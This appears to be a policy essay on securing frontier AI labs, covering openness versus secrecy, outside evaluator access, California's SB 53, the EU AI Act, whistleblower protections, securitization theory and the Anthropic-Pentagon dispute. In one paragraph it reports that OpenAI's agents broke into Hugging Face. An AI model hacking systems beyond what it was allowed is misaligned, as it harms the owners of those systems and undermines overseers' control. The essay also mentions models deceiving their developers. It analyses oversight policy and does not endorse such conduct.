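Nuclear weapons scientists working in secret got some predictions right and others wrong. Kokotajlo mentions the physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations in secret and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. But in 1954 designers from Los Alamos overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and their Castle Bravo bomb exploded with 15 megatons of force, about two and a half times what they had predicted. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A wider group of physicists might have caught the mistake.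 AI researchers have no equivalent of nuclear physics to calculate from, which makes second opinions more valuable.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would speed up the AI race. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can either way, and China to find out what American labs are doing even if the American public doesn't. He says the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That is nearly right, though a few congressional leaders learned of the project in 1944. Harry Truman, who had tried to look into its spending as a senator, heard the full story only after he became president in 1945.

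His argument is weaker when applied to other American labs, which presumably spy on each other much less than states spy on them. When a lab announces a breakthrough, a competitor one month behind learns that it is possible and worth pursuing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that openness about capabilities can make a close race more dangerous.

### What openness helps and what it harms

Bostrom published his analysis in 2017, when the leading companies still regularly shared their research. He found that the effects of openness depend on what a lab is open about.

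Bostrom worried that if labs shared their code and scientific ideas, the final stage of a race would be closer, because everyone would have the same methods and differ only in computing power and data. A leader in a close race can't stop for six months to finish its safety work, or accept a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Aschenbrenner has much the same worry about spies stealing labs' methods.

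He thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about a lab's goals and how it governs itself, since competitors who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners. He found openness about capabilities harder to judge, because it would help governments and the public prepare but could also intensify the race.

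Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RAND's example of a method worth stealing, came partly out of safety research. A lab can publish evidence that a model deceives its users without helping a competitor much, but publishing the training method that fixed the problem may help a lot.

Bostrom also considered a lab that starts out open and closes later, when the race becomes close. But nobody can rely on a promise of openness that the lab can withdraw. OpenAI, which he described as having openness built into its brand, later released its first reasoning model without explaining how it trained the model.

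### Could 10,000 outsiders study a locked model?

Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in his AI Futures Project essay. The weights would stay closed, but the lab would publish its best internal test results and its argument that the public is safe. Employees could criticize that argument on social media without the lab checking their posts. At least 10,000 outside researchers would also get closely monitored access to every model the lab uses internally.

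Whether this is compatible with guarding the weights depends on how much the researchers use the model. Suppose each keeps one copy busy 5% of the time, and a copy writes 50 tokens a second at four bytes each. An average of 500 copies would be running, and their output would need a connection of 0.8 megabits per second. A thief who took over the whole connection would need nearly four months to copy a 1-terabyte file. That is close to the low end of estimates of China's current lag, so the risk would be uncomfortable but not unreasonable.

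A bigger obstacle is that the SL5 network has no outside connection. The lab would have to either bring the researchers into the secure site, which isn't practical for 10,000 people, or put a copy of the model somewhere less secure.

The researchers would be a minor source of distillation compared with ordinary commercial access. At that rate of use, one dishonest researcher could collect about 80 million tokens a year, so a rival would have to recruit about 13 researchers to collect a billion tokens in a year, and the lab would be watching all of them. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens through commercial access.

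For the most dangerous models, having a few evaluators work inside the secure site would be safer than giving outsiders access. The evaluators could also examine training records and talk to staff, which outside users can't do. But a handful of people can't replace thousands of outside users, and the company can control what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence on AI research. A fair rule would let the company redact its methods but not the evaluators' conclusions, and let the evaluators say publicly whether the missing evidence matters.

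### What the law makes labs reveal

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights. They must summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

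*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own precautions but gives government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 lets a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This is a sensible way to combine security with openness. But the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal agency. This is a larger gap, because a lab that signed a secrecy agreement with an intelligence service might escape some of its duties to the public. Locking down labs would encourage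 such agreements.

The law has already helped outsiders check on a lab. In its published framework, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three in four areas of risk, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no such ratings for three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, and accused the company of breaking the law. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. Either way, nobody could have made the complaint if the framework had been secret. However, the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

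OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the first year of SB 53, California's AI safety law. The state said the incident fell below the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has since asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing.

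Anthropic's Sam McCandlish faults California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and his company wants to lower it to 10²⁵, according to IT之家. That would cover more models but leave the definition of a reportable incident too narrow. A developer has to report an incident only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe that does over $1 billion of damage, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company wouldn't have to tell California that a foreign spy had copied its model if nobody was hurt. Requiring developers to report any theft of these weights would help both security and oversight.

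The European Union's AI Act gives officials more access. Companies must report serious incidents involving the most capable models to the EU's AI Office and provide technical documents on request, including the computing power they used in training. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it. Officials must protect trade secrets. But the Act excludes systems built solely for military, defence or national security use. It also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which could leave out models that a lab uses only internally.

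### Can a worried employee speak?

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused when he left. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of the lock-down, the same year for allegedly leaking information. He says the supposed leak was a document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He also believes that his warning to the board about Chinese spies contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denies that it did.

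SB 53 forbids labs to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on another team who found a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking.

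Those who qualify for protection may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person each month on their complaint. The protection doesn't cover talking to a journalist or an outside scientist. This keeps secrets from spreading, but the public may never hear about the danger if officials do nothing.

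The EU's whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees too, and lets people go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. It doesn't override the rules on classified information.

Secrecy rules are the main problem with relying on whistleblower laws in a locked-down lab. In the United States, disclosing classified information without permission can be a crime. Kokotajlo also worries that a president who was already a partner in a secret project would treat anyone who exposed it as a traitor.

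RAND lists whistleblower protection as a security measure, with good reason. Employees with a safe way to report a danger are less likely to take documents to a newspaper, and foreign intelligence services look for people with grievances. A locked-down lab would need inspectors cleared to hear its secrets but independent of both the company and the agencies working with it.

### Ten kinds of information

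Krakovna asked in *Clopen AI* (2016) which parts of AI research should be open and which closed, and found that even people in AI safety disagreed. The table gives one possible answer for a frontier lab today. "Authority" means that a regulator with expert staff and secure storage would keep a copy. "Closed" means that inspectors may look at the information at the lab but not take it away.

| Information | Who should have it | Reason |
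|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Closed | Anyone with a copy can run the model without safeguards |
| Training recipes | Closed | They would improve every model a rival trains |
| Alarm settings and the names of people who can copy the weights | Closed | They would tell spies what to avoid and whom to approach |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Authority | Officials need time to prepare, but an announcement could speed up rivals |
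| Weapons questions used in tests, and attacks that beat the safeguards | Authority | Officials can check the tests, while criminals could use the answers |
| Full incident reports | Authority | They may describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet |
| Test results for released models | Open | Customers and researchers can compare them with what they see |
| The argument that a model is safe | Open, with redactions | More people can look for mistakes |
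| Evidence of dangerous behaviour, and ways to detect it | Open | Other labs probably have the same problems |
| Total computing power and overall progress in training | Open | Outsiders can check whether a lab is keeping to a limit |

Inspectors shouldn't take away copies of the most valuable items, because governments lose secrets too. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

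backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, under which labs could safely publish their training methods because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. That would let far more researchers examine the methods. But if strong models need as little computing power as Anthropic reports, governments would have to monitor smaller clusters than the plan's supporters may have expected. Labs should keep their training methods secret until governments can monitor those clusters.

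Labs long treated their training progress as one of their most sensitive secrets, but that has started to change. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and Anthropic followed less than two weeks later. Pachocki wants the labs to agree on a limit for this measure until they are better at monitoring and understanding their models, 机器之心 reports. Labs could hardly enforce such a limit if they hid their pre-training loss from each other. McCandlish accepts that publishing Anthropic's computing figures hurts the company competitively, but he thinks the issue has become too important to keep them secret.

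The hardest decision is how to disclose what unreleased models can do. Kokotajlo would make their abilities public at once, which gives outsiders the most time to object. Telling an authority first is safer in a close race, but only if the authority eventually informs the public. It might instead classify what it receives, as the federal government does with its framework for testing models. The law should therefore set a date for publishing a summary, perhaps six months after the lab starts using a model internally. California already has a modest version of this rule for incidents. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

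## When does information security become securitization?

A government can withhold what a lab tells it about a dangerous model if it treats the information as a matter of national survival. Scholars of international relations call the shift to treating an issue this way "securitization". Parts of the lock-down depend on securitization, but a lab can also buy better security without anyone declaring an emergency.

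### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at a Danish peace research institute. Its main text is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998). A securitization has four parts, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory:

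- A speaker, usually someone with power, declares that something faces a threat to its existence.
- The thing under threat has an accepted claim to survive. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or a species.
- An audience accepts the declaration. It may be the public, a parliament or a handful of officials.
- The audience's acceptance makes emergency measures legitimate, even though they would normally break the rules.

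If the audience refuses, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike, which he said would endanger the nation's defence. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no power to do it, and the owners got their mills back.

The size of a danger doesn't determine whether people securitize it. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism, yet since 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and wars. The theory is about what people let a government do once they agree that survival is at stake, and it doesn't imply that terrorism is imaginary.

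In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver rejects the common assumption that more security is better and calls for "less security, more politics!" He argues that when officials call something a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means they need, and can use that right to take control of the issue. His main example is Cold War Eastern Europe, where communist governments treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a threat. West Germany tried to remove some of their excuses through détente, by reassuring them that their borders and regimes were safe. Wæver thinks this arguably softened those societies and helped make the revolutions of 1989 possible.

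He calls the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining "desecuritization". Some scholars reply that certain dangers, such as climate change, are so serious that governments should securitize them, because nothing else would mobilize enough money and effort. Aschenbrenner could make the same argument about AI. The theory can't settle that dispute because it only explains how issues come to be treated as emergencies, not whether they should be.

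### From computer security to cyber security

Engineers who protect computers didn't originally think in these terms. In *Computer Security*, Nissenbaum, Friedman and Felten (2001) contrast two ideas of what computer security is for. The ordinary one is to protect people's property, privacy and control over their own machines. The other, borrowed from national security, is to protect the nation from ruin, which can justify curtailing freedoms, lifting restraints on security agencies and bypassing democratic procedures. They also noticed that technology firms were presenting themselves as vital to the nation and therefore deserving of extraordinary protection.

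AI companies now do something similar. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that they had thoroughly adopted the language of national security in their advice to the US government on its AI Action Plan. That language turns a choice with many reasonable answers into a yes-or-no question about survival. The exceptional measure here may be freedom from regulation, so a lab could gain from an emergency that also gives the state more power over its staff.

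By 2009, the view of computer security as a national security matter had largely prevailed. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, describe cyber security as computer security plus securitization. They noticed that warnings about it relied on chains of disasters that had never happened, such as a power failure that spreads to banks, trains and the army. People warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" had no precedent to cite like the one Hiroshima gave campaigners against nuclear war, so their warnings were easy to dismiss as exaggerated and impossible to refute.

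No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier lab's weights, which weakens warnings about such theft. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that people will accept such a threat more easily because it is abstract and nothing in their experience contradicts it. But such a warning can still be right. In 1991 an American expert board wrote that the country's luck with computer attacks would soon run out. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which the US government blames on the Russian military, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The board had identified a real danger, though its warning was early and the damage fell well short of the worst scenarios.

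### Two ways to ask for the same walls

According to RAND's 2024 report on model weights, a lab that wants to stop a given class of attacker probably needs the measures at the matching security level. This claim is conditional, so someone could accept it and still decide that stopping a leading state isn't worth the cost. The company, its investors and lawmakers would have to debate that as they would any other decision.

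Situational Awareness is a much clearer case, with all the parts of a securitizing move and officials in Washington as its main audience. Aschenbrenner writes that the labs' secrets should be protected like stealth bomber blueprints, that failure will soon be irreversible, and that the survival of the free world is at stake. He describes the labs as complacent and says only the government can provide the security they need.

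Yet he recommends RAND's report as the best public guide to the details, and his proposals for buildings and chips are much the same as the report's. The main difference is in how he wants the state to treat people. He lists the power to threaten leakers with prison among the advantages of government help, and he wants staff to have "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", but doesn't say whether he means the building, the job or the country.

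His argument that private companies can't protect the weights relies heavily on one unnamed security expert. The expert estimated that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the chance of theft below 10%. One person's estimate is weak support for the most drastic step in the proposal, especially since RAND's experts hardly agreed about the highest security levels.

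Part of his chapter is quite ordinary, however. He thinks labs could copy secretive hedge funds and, without the government's help, protect themselves much better against everyday industrial espionage.

RAND's conditional style also carries a risk. Hansen and Nissenbaum call it "technification" when an issue is presented as one that only experts can resolve, so that a political choice looks neutral. A scale from SL1 to SL5 encourages people to ask how soon a lab can reach the top, when they should first ask whether it needs to. Nevo's later call for a national effort to reach SL5 was a political argument about what the country should pay for.

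### Five tests for a lab measure

The Copenhagen School wrote about states and whole issues, so its theory needs some adaptation before anyone can apply it to a door lock or an employment contract. These questions follow from its main parts:

1. Would a failure cause an ordinary loss, such as money or customers, or does the case for the measure depend on survival?
2. Does the measure suspend ordinary law, individual rights or independent review?
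3. Who decides, and whose agreement do they need?
4. Can people end the measure through an ordinary decision?
5. Would a bank or a drug company do the same to protect its own secrets?

The question about law, rights and review matters most, because emergency measures break the usual rules, while even expensive precautions follow them. The question about survival matters least, because a security chief could say that the nation depends on everyone's passwords even though passwords are an ordinary precaution.

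| Measure | Usual justification | Does it suspend ordinary rules? | Who can end it? | Would a bank or drug company do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Ordinary loss | No | The company | Yes |
| Insider monitoring | Ordinary loss | No, if it respects privacy and labour law | The company | Yes |
| Air-gapped data centre | Survival | No | The company | Only for small, critical systems |
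| Government clearances | Survival | Partly, because courts rarely review refusals | The government | Only for secret government work |
| Travel bans | Survival | Yes, if the state imposes them | The government or a court | No |
| Prison for leaks | Either | It depends on the law | Congress, or a court in a single case | Yes, for theft of trade secrets |
| State takeover | Survival | Yes, unless a law already allows it | The government, Congress or a court | Regulators do it to failing banks |

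Two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, is not securitization. Insider monitoring is more intrusive but also familiar. American stockbroking firms, for example, must review their employees' business messages, and this is not treated as an emergency measure.

An air gap, which isolates computers from outside networks, is a drastic measure that can still be ordinary in law. Companies that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most important cryptographic keys on computers with no network connection. Air-gapping a whole data centre would be unusual, and its supporters justify it as necessary for survival, but it takes away nobody's rights and the company can reverse it at any time.

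A lab that required government clearances for all its researchers would hand many of its hiring decisions to officials whom hardly anyone can overrule. People who are refused a clearance can mostly appeal only within the clearance system. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal employment board couldn't reconsider the merits of a refusal, and judges have mostly stayed out of such cases since.

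Travel restrictions can be more severe when a state imposes them. An employer that asks staff to report foreign trips, as in RAND's plans for protecting algorithmic secrets, can at worst dismiss someone who refuses, while a state can stop that person at the airport. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the State Department couldn't deny passports to suspected communists without authority from Congress, but in 1981 it let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. American courts would therefore probably resist a general ban on travel by AI researchers but might accept one for a few people with dangerous knowledge. China may be less hesitant to restrict travel. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports.

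American law already allows up to ten years in prison for stealing an ordinary trade secret, so prison terms for leaks aren't by themselves a clear sign of an emergency. The trade secret law requires an intent to benefit somebody other than the owner, so it usually doesn't cover an employee who warns a journalist about a dangerous model. The laws on classified information are much harsher, and courts haven't accepted the defence that the public needed to know. Whether the law distinguishes between a spy and a whistleblower therefore matters more than whether leakers can go to prison.

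Nuclear secrecy goes further. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its writer had researched without access to classified documents. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Unlike an air gap or a clearance requirement, a similar rule for training methods would make it illegal for outside researchers to publish their own ideas.

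Even a state takeover can be an ordinary legal procedure. In March 2023 regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank and put a federal agency in charge, and within about two weeks the agency had sold most of the business. Truman's seizure of the steel mills took less from the owners, who kept ownership and expected to regain control. But Congress had set out in advance when officials may take over a bank, whereas Truman relied on an emergency he had declared himself. If Congress wants the option of taking over a lab that can't protect a dangerous model, it should define the grounds and the time limit before the need arises.

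### Whose survival?

The best-known use of this theory against the lock-down is a July 2024 online essay against Aschenbrenner. The critic argues that Aschenbrenner should have presented AI as a threat to everybody rather than to the United States and its allies.

By the critic's count, *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential," only one clearly refers to the danger of AI itself, while three refer to a race with China. Word counts are crude evidence, and Aschenbrenner also wants labs to contain misaligned models, but the counts fit his greatest fear, theft by China or another adversary.

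Wæver's work suggests why a theft might attract more attention than an accident. He doubted that environmental damage belonged under "security", partly because nobody intends it, whereas traditional security is a contest between opposing wills. Chinese espionage fits that tradition, but a lab's misjudgment of its own training method doesn't, even if the mistake would do more harm.

The critic's evidence comes from Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar who asked why powerful states so often fail to act against dangers to the whole human race. The abstract of his dissertation, which the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces, describes three main cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He concluded that states cooperate when the great powers agree that humanity is at risk, but fail to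 when fear of "the Other" is stronger than fear of the shared danger.

The critic infers from this that Aschenbrenner's framing is itself dangerous. Once officials believe that the nation's survival depends on being first, a pause or a joint international project looks like surrender. They would also find it hard to use a lead to work on safety, because people who think in terms of survival never feel far enough ahead. The Manhattan Project was started for fear of a German atomic bomb, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but nearly all his colleagues kept working on the bomb.

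This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's hope that a protected lead would allow some caution. However, private competition can have the same effect. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause without any order from the military.

The critic's essay accepts that stronger cyber security and limits on the spread of model weights could be useful, and says that governments and companies can adopt them through ordinary politics. That covers every measure on the ladder up to the air gap, and perhaps some government vetting.

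### Can a warning create the threat?

In the comments, one reader felt that Aschenbrenner was trying to make his prediction come true by talking about it. Another replied that Aschenbrenner was mostly making claims about the world, and that anyone who thought they were false should explain why. This commenter added that he did nothing wrong by stating the claims if they were true.

This reply is right that describing espionage doesn't cause it. Linwei Ding began copying Google's documents two years before the essay appeared, and labs with weak security would be easy to steal from whatever anyone wrote about them.

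Other parts of Aschenbrenner's forecast do depend on what people believe. If officials find his predictions convincing, spy agencies are more likely to make AI their top priority, and Washington is more likely to take over the leading project. Aschenbrenner thought China's leaders hadn't yet understood how important AI would be. If he was right, his essay comparing it to the atomic bomb could have helped them understand, and so encouraged the spying he feared. But one essay probably made little difference, since the labs were saying similar things.

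It is also hard to tell whether his audience accepted the argument. In November 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress made a programme "like the Manhattan Project" for AGI its leading recommendation. An advisory body can't grant emergency powers, so in the Copenhagen School's terms this was another securitizing move. It is unclear how much Aschenbrenner influenced the commission.

A different reader found a logical gap in the critic's use of Sears. Sears counts a case as a failure only if states don't do enough to reduce the danger. The critic had written that national framing leads to such failures and is therefore dangerous "definitionally". The reader objected that nobody can prove a fact about the world by defining a word. The critic admitted this was badly put and said the question is whether national framing causes the failures.

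It's hard to tell from the case studies whether talk of national survival makes cooperation fail. States that already distrust each other are more likely to talk that way and less likely to cooperate, so rivalry might cause both. The critic counts the convention on biological weapons as at least a partial success, but the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A shared belief that a weapon threatens everyone doesn't stop a government from cheating if nobody can inspect its laboratories.

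Other readers doubted that the critic's alternative was feasible. One thought Aschenbrenner was wrong to present his plan as inevitable but still more likely to be right about what to do. Another thought political opposition to regulating AI was so strong that only national security officials seemed able to get anything done. The critic replied that the failure of one plan doesn't make a worse plan wise. That is fair, but it doesn't help someone choose between the plans that could pass.

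### Where the tests give no clear answer

Any worldwide effort to treat AI as a threat to humanity would face the same five questions. Enforcing a global pause would require inspectors with access to large data centres everywhere and a body to punish governments that refused. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. It could do both. An emergency declared on behalf of everyone might be harder to end than a national one, because no outside government would be left to object.

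It is also unclear who counts as the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, argues that the Copenhagen School never properly explained how to tell when an audience has accepted a claim. In 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to persuade the public that Iraq was a threat that justified war, but he won the vote in Parliament and the invasion went ahead. A lab's staff, its board and Congress could disagree in the same way, and employees might have to obey a rule they think is absurd.

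Security measures imposed by private contract are also hard to classify. A lab could write RAND's strictest rules for researchers, such as living on site, into its contracts and pay staff millions of dollars to agree. The measures would look ordinary under the question about law and rights, because no law would be suspended and no official would be involved. But the employees would live much like cleared staff in a weapons programme. Their main safeguard is the freedom to resign, which protects them less if every frontier lab has the same rules.

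The distinction between normal and emergency rules also fits poorly with powers that governments have had for decades. Export controls and security clearances began in wartime and are now routine law, so officials can extend them to AI without any dramatic speech. Burton and Lain argue in *Desecuritising cybersecurity* that this happened with computer attacks, and that military and intelligence agencies took the lead, classified too much, and set a pattern that has been hard to change. The distinction fits even worse in China, where *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the state already treats AI risks as matters of social stability and national development. A Chinese lab may therefore accept, without an emergency, controls that would be extraordinary in California.

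Secrecy makes any of these measures harder to end. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) points out that people can't campaign to lift an emergency if the government is withholding the facts that would persuade them to. An expiry date helps less if officials can keep renewing the measure. Since 1951 the US government has been able to order private inventors to keep inventions secret if publication might harm national security. The orders last a year unless officials renew them, yet thousands are in force and some have lasted for decades. For AI labs, a better rule would make the measure lapse unless Congress votes to continue it, after hearing from reviewers who have seen the secret evidence and don't work for the agency seeking the extension.

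The comparison between labs and drug companies also depends on the kind of drug company. A firm that makes aspirin doesn't ask the FBI to check its chemists. But after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians in 2001, Congress required FBI checks on everyone with access to certain dangerous germs and toxins, including staff at private companies. The law also bars some people from access, such as most foreign nationals from countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. These rules began as a response to an emergency and are now an ordinary condition of the job. They apply only to people with access to the germs and toxins, so a similar law for AI could cover only the custodians of a frontier model's weights.

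## Does partnership with intelligence agencies protect the labs or absorb them?

The FBI vets the people who handle anthrax but doesn't run the laboratories where they work. Supporters of locking down AI labs hope for a similar arrangement, in which intelligence agencies help a lab keep spies out and the lab remains a private company. In 2026 the US government offered labs this kind of help. It also blacklisted a lab it had cleared for Top Secret work and made that lab take its two best models off the market.

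### What only a government can offer

Aschenbrenner argues for partnership because intelligence agencies have capabilities a company can't buy. They intercept other states' communications, so they sometimes learn that a company is a target before the company does. They can search classified files when they vet someone. They also employ people who break into well-defended networks and know which defences slowed them down. A lab's own security team knows only about the attacks it detects, which is why Brianna Rosen wants the labs to receive classified threat assessments.

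The consultancy Gladstone AI argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that no existing lab or data centre was secure enough for a national effort to build superintelligence. Gladstone's founders had talked to more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, special forces veterans and lab staff. The founders reported that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. That would be sabotage rather than theft, but a former saboteur would spot this sort of weakness, which a software engineer might miss.

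An older case shows both the appeal and the risk of such help. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its network. The Washington Post reported that Google then turned to the NSA, which both intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive systems. When a civil-liberties group asked for records of the arrangement, the NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and an appeals court backed the agency in 2012. The following year, documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA showed that the agency and its British counterpart were copying data as it passed between Google's own data centres overseas.

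Google may still have been right to ask the NSA for help, since the agency probably knew more about Chinese hackers than anyone Google could hire. But an agency that both spies and protects has mixed motives. If it finds a flaw in software that the labs use, it can warn them or keep the flaw secret for its own operations. The NSA kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and warned Microsoft only after someone stole the tool that exploited it. The NotPetya attack later used that tool. Germany dealt with this conflict in 1991 by moving computer security from its foreign intelligence service to a separate civilian office.

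### The cleared company that became a supply-chain risk

Anthropic had the kind of partnership Aschenbrenner recommends. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

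That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract that would let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It had no technical means of enforcing either one and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a term for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since he would be treating the company as a danger in one case and as indispensable in the other. Anthropic refused. On 27 February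 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so two courts heard the dispute, and they disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first designation, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

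In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, with one of the three judges dissenting (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

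The Pentagon has a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that elected leaders and their officials should decide how to fight a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a vital technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract, with Anthropic's offered help in the changeover, and banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic goes much further. Anthropic told the appeals court that its ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*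 (2026), from CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

The blacklisting protected no secrets, because the Pentagon's complaint was that Anthropic might tamper with its own model, not that spies might steal it. The dispute was about control, and the Pentagon gained some. In January Hegseth had ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, and he told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised its concerns. The 18 months of vetting counted for little once Anthropic said no, which matters for any lab considering a partnership.

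### Help for willing companies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, covers both protection and control. Its protection provisions are close to what advocates of the lock-down have asked for. The memorandum, which mentions distillation by name, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint exercises in which friendly attackers test AI systems, help to vet staff, and make data centres safer. They may also give labs the sort of technical support that defence contractors receive.

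Help with vetting could be especially valuable to a private lab. The 120 days ended in early October. Any such partnerships the agencies have formed could fill some of the gaps that the SL5 Task Force says a private company can't fill alone.

Other parts of the memorandum treat the labs as suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can make an exception for up to a year, and sharing threat intelligence is one of the permitted reasons. So a lab that has a dispute with its military customers might need an exception to keep receiving some warnings about spies.

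The government is reasonable to worry that an AI company could shut off a system the military relies on in the middle of a war. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they don't own and couldn't replicate.

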